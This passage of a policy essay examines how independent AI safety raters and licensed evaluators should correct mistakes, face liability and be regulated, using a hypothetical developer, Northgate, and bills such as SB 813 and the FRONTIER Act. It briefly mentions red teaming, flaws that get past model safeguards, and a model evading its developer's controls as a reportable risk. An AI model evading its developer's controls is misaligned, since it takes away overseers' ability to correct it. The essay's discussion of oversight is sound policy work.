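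A cheaper solution is for both sides to agree in advance on an outside reviewer and a list of questions, such as when the laboratory finished the test and which version of the model it tested. The reviewer reads the log and answers the questions, and Northgate agrees beforehand that the rater may publish the answers. The rater never holds the log, so nobody can subpoena it from the rater. The rater pays the reviewer's $1,000 fee to avoid suspicion that Northgate bought the answers.

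The reviewer confirms the February date on April 16, and on April 19 the rater adds this notice above the original finding:

"Correction, April 19: On April 5 we wrote that Northgate released the model before running the promised test. That was wrong. An independent reviewer has seen a record that a laboratory completed the test on February 24. Northgate has not published the results, and we have not seen them."

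The old sentence stays on the page, crossed out, so that earlier readers can tell what changed. Northgate's score for keeping promises goes up, but its score for transparency doesn't. The rater also e-mails the correction to its subscribers and to other raters that use its data, then checks whether it drew the same conclusion from any other company's silence. These steps take about a day and a half.

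Northgate may add a reply of up to 200 words and link to anything longer on its own website. The rater should read the reply before posting it. If Northgate used the reply to call a named former employee a liar, the rater could be liable for repeating the accusation.

The reviewer's answers also show that Northgate trained the model for two more days after the test, so the laboratory didn't test the exact version the public received. The rater gives Northgate half the available points for keeping its promise, and Northgate appeals for full marks. The score is contestable because the promise didn't say how much a developer could change a model before having to repeat the test.

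A new outsider hears the appeal over two days for $2,000 and publishes the reasons for the decision. The rating stays up during the appeal, and each side gets one appeal per finding. The two former employees can also appeal, because otherwise appeals could only raise the score. They might argue that the extra training weakened the model's safeguards and that Northgate deserves no points.

The whole case takes about three days of staff time and $3,000. Three such cases a year would use at least 12% of the income of a group as small as The Midas Project, so the rater should budget for them before it starts making accusations.

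### Who should bear the loss

Northgate corrected the record within two weeks of publication, but the cancelled contract cost it $2 million in profit. Whether it could recover that money would depend on the liability rule:

| Rule | Who bears the $2 million loss | How the rater is likely to behave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The rater, if a court thinks a careful rater would have waited for more proof; otherwise Northgate | Checks more, but drops findings it can't fully document |
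| Gross negligence | Northgate, unless the rater was extremely careless, for example by not reading the denial | Keeps up basic checks and publishes more of the difficult findings |
| Malice only | Northgate, unless the rater lied or was reckless about the truth | Publishes most readily, with little legal reason to fix mistakes later |
| Safe harbour for fair procedure | Northgate, if the rater believed its finding and followed the required steps | Follows the steps, perhaps mechanically, and corrects quickly |

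American legislators can't choose freely among the rules in this table, because the First Amendment already requires Northgate to prove actual malice if it is a public figure. The other rules matter more for claims about little-known companies, confidential reports, and raters in other countries.

Ordinary negligence is the most dangerous rule for a small rater because jurors could reasonably disagree about whether two sources were enough, which would make it hard for a judge to end the case early. Suppose the rater has ten findings like this one and is right about nine of them. If fear of a lawsuit makes it drop all ten, it avoids one false accusation but leaves nine real violations unreported. Northgate might not gain much from winning. A rater with $600,000 in the bank and no insurance can't pay $2 million, so a verdict for that amount would put the rater out of business and leave Northgate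 with most of its loss.

A gross negligence rule, like the European Union's for credit rating agencies, protects a rater from liability for ordinary mistakes. But a rater with readers in several countries can't be sure what counts as gross negligence in each country.

A malice-only rule gives the most protection to accusations that are true but hard to document. Its weakness is that a rater that refused to correct its page after seeing the log might face little legal risk, because American courts generally consider what a publisher believed when it published. Northgate would have to rely on the rater's concern for its reputation for a correction.

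A conditional safe harbour could bar damages for an honest mistake if the rater gave notice, published the company's answer, and corrected the mistake within 14 days of seeing proof. Credit bureaus have a similar arrangement, in which they are protected from most defamation suits but must reinvestigate disputed information. A judge should be able to check every condition from dated documents. A condition such as "the rater gave the reply reasonable consideration" would lead to the same long argument as an ordinary negligence claim.

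California already has a narrower rule for news. Someone who sues a daily or weekly news publication for defamation can generally recover only provable financial losses, unless they asked for a correction and didn't get one. An index published twice a year probably wouldn't qualify. Even if it did, the rule wouldn't protect the rater from a claim for Northgate's lost profit, which is a provable financial loss.

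The safe harbour should be optional, so a rater that skips the steps keeps whatever protection it already had. Otherwise a rater with an urgent warning would have to choose between warning people quickly and keeping its legal protection. An American court might also object to a law that requires anyone who criticises a company to publish the company's reply.

Northgate would never dispute a rating that was too lenient. A safe harbour that also covers lawsuits by users should therefore require the rater to consider objections from outsiders.

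### Testing a model and publishing a verdict

The best-known proposal for a safe harbour in AI safety, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), would protect people who test models rather than organisations that rate developers. Their tests include red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper argues that the terms of service companies use to prevent misuse also discourage honest testing. A researcher who asks a model for weapons instructions to see whether it refuses looks much like someone who wants the instructions, and the company may suspend both accounts.

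Longpre and colleagues want major developers to commit to two protections for safety research in the public interest, a legal one against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. These would help a rater that wanted to test Northgate's model itself. But Northgate could keep both commitments and still sue for defamation over the sentence about the missing test, because the rater wrote it without using the model.

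Laws that protect publishing, such as anti-SLAPP laws, don't stop a developer from closing the account that a rater needs for its next test. A rater that both tests models and grades companies therefore needs separate protections for testing and publishing.

A voluntary safe harbour also binds only the developers that offer it, and its value depends on who decides which research is in the public interest. If Northgate decides, it can exclude its harshest critic from protection. Having someone outside the company decide would make the safe harbour much stronger.

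Researchers have since worked on how outsiders should report the problems they find. *FLARE-AI* (2026), on flaw reporting for AI, cites earlier work on coordinated disclosure, a practice borrowed from computer security. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing the details. The delay makes sense for a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because attackers could use the details before the company fixes the problem.

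A long wait before publication makes much less sense for a broken promise. Northgate can't run a test before a release that has already happened, so keeping the finding secret for three months would mainly protect its reputation. If the rater found both a missing test and a way past the model's safeguards, it could report the missing test after two weeks and hold back the details of the safeguard flaw until Northgate had fixed it.

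### Evaluators with an official role

Legislators have mostly focused on a different kind of rater, one that developers hire and the government approves. California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and does not require developers to hire these auditors, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

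A designated organisation may charge market rates to the developer it assesses, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's competence.

As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have given certified developers an affirmative defence against some civil claims, Pillsbury explains. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. A later version would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is better for auditors' independence than the original proposal, because developers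 would have had far more reason to lobby for a certificate that could defeat a billion-dollar claim.

The law gives auditors no immunity and gives the companies they assess no right to dispute a finding. If a designated organisation made the same mistake about Northgate, the company could ask for a correction or complain to the agency about the organisation's competence. A complaint could threaten the organisation's whole business over one wrong sentence, so a separate procedure for correcting factual errors would be better for both sides.

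### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, is a more demanding bill that Congress has not passed. It would require the very largest developers to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records. The evaluator would report at least every six months.

Each report would go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft that only it had seen. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a description of each redaction and the reason for it. Certain federal and state officials could ask the department to review a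 redaction that seemed too broad, but the bill doesn't give the evaluator that right.

This would deal well with Northgate's confidential log, because the evaluator could ask to read it. It would deal less well with the false accusation, because sending the report to everyone at once prevents lobbying but also removes the formal chance to catch a mistake before others see it, and the developer's 14-day answer is about fixing problems, not disputing them. An evaluator that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to report it, but the bill sets no deadline for withdrawing a finding that was too harsh.

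The bill would also protect licensed evaluators from some lawsuits. Nobody could sue an evaluator over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the evaluator's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. An insurer that lost money in such a catastrophe would have no claim, even if the evaluator had been careless. But the immunity clause doesn't mention defamation, so a developer could still sue over a harsh report.

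That combination alone would push evaluators towards leniency, but the licensing rules would also give them a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An evaluator might therefore recommend more fixes than it thought necessary, to protect its licence.

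### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's reporting on the bill's rules for evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, such as a model evading its developer's controls, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

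In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

The court hearing would let a wrongly accused developer present its evidence before anyone acted on the evaluator's mistake, but waiting for it would be much more dangerous than acting first if the evaluator were right. In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the department restrict a model first. The developer could then get a fast hearing at which the department would have to justify its order, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

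Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represented proposals it had already outlined. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering Congress such a weak starting point was itself a bad sign.

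The next month, Anthropic's chief executive outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of its five principles is testing and auditing. Another is embedding evaluators in the companies, which Anthropic had already committed to.

An embedded evaluator at Northgate might have found the laboratory's log before anyone made an accusation. But access doesn't give an evaluator the right to publish, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. Aswad asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends largely on whether the law or the company sets the terms.

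### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing worry most about raters that depend on the companies they rate. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and some rely directly on money from AI companies. If developers can choose among self-certified evaluators, they have a reason to choose an undemanding one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

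Voluntary standards may not ensure that evaluators are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman argues that the rules don't cover recent employment at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers. The rules require an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but don't expressly forbid the competitor to control it. He also thinks they could not stop an evaluator from going easy on a company for fear of not being invited back.

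*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by SB 813's sponsor Fathom, offers financial auditing as a model. It describes how the United States built shared accounting standards, licences, codes of conduct and clear liability over decades, often after scandals. Accreditation could also help raters get evidence. The European think tank interface argues that companies would share more with evaluators if the EU's AI Office accredited the evaluators and protected commercial secrets.

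Opponents of licensing can answer that Enron's auditor also had licensed accountants. A licence also gives power to whoever can revoke it. The Federal Trade Commission's dispute with NewsGuard shows what a hostile government might do. A developer with friends in government could call a critic incompetent instead of disproving its findings. Companies may also influence the standards. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts.

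Another risk is locking in the standards too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. A licensed evaluator might keep using an approved test after better ones appeared. The organisation's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

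Supporters have reasonable replies to both points. After Enron, Congress created a new body to inspect auditors, which suggests that the old licences were too weak, not that licensing was a mistake. Engineers from the companies know things about AI systems that regulators don't, and they can advise on standards without controlling what the standards say. The FRONTIER Act would also require the department to revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete, though officials might be slow to notice.

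But a licence wouldn't remove the conflict of interest that Bak-Coleman describes. The FRONTIER Act would force a developer to open its records to the evaluator it hired, but the developer would still choose which evaluator to hire next time, so the evaluator would worry about losing a contract instead of losing access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body could stop evaluators depending on developers for contracts if it also assigned them to companies.

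Some critics can already risk losing a developer's goodwill. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* says that Redwood Research depends little on official relationships with developers and that losing them would be "by no means an existential threat". Organisations in that position can say things a hired evaluator might not, but a licence would give them another relationship to protect.

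The two sides disagree less if the licence covers only evaluators whose work has legal force. When the law makes a developer hire an evaluator, or lets the evaluator's report trigger an emergency order, the public has good reason to demand qualifications and a way to remove bad evaluators. A nonprofit that publishes a free grade has no such power. Requiring it to get a licence before publishing would probably violate the First Amendment, and would let officials silence the people best placed to criticise licensed evaluators.

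Appeals raise a similar fear, since a developer with 20 lawyers could contest every finding and a rater with four employees would struggle to keep up. But without an appeal, Northgate would have had to accept whatever the rater decided about its half-points. The critics are right to object if publication has to wait for the appeal or if the developer chooses who hears it. The developer has much less power to obstruct if each finding can be appealed only once, the appeal is open to outsiders, and the rating stays public during the appeal.
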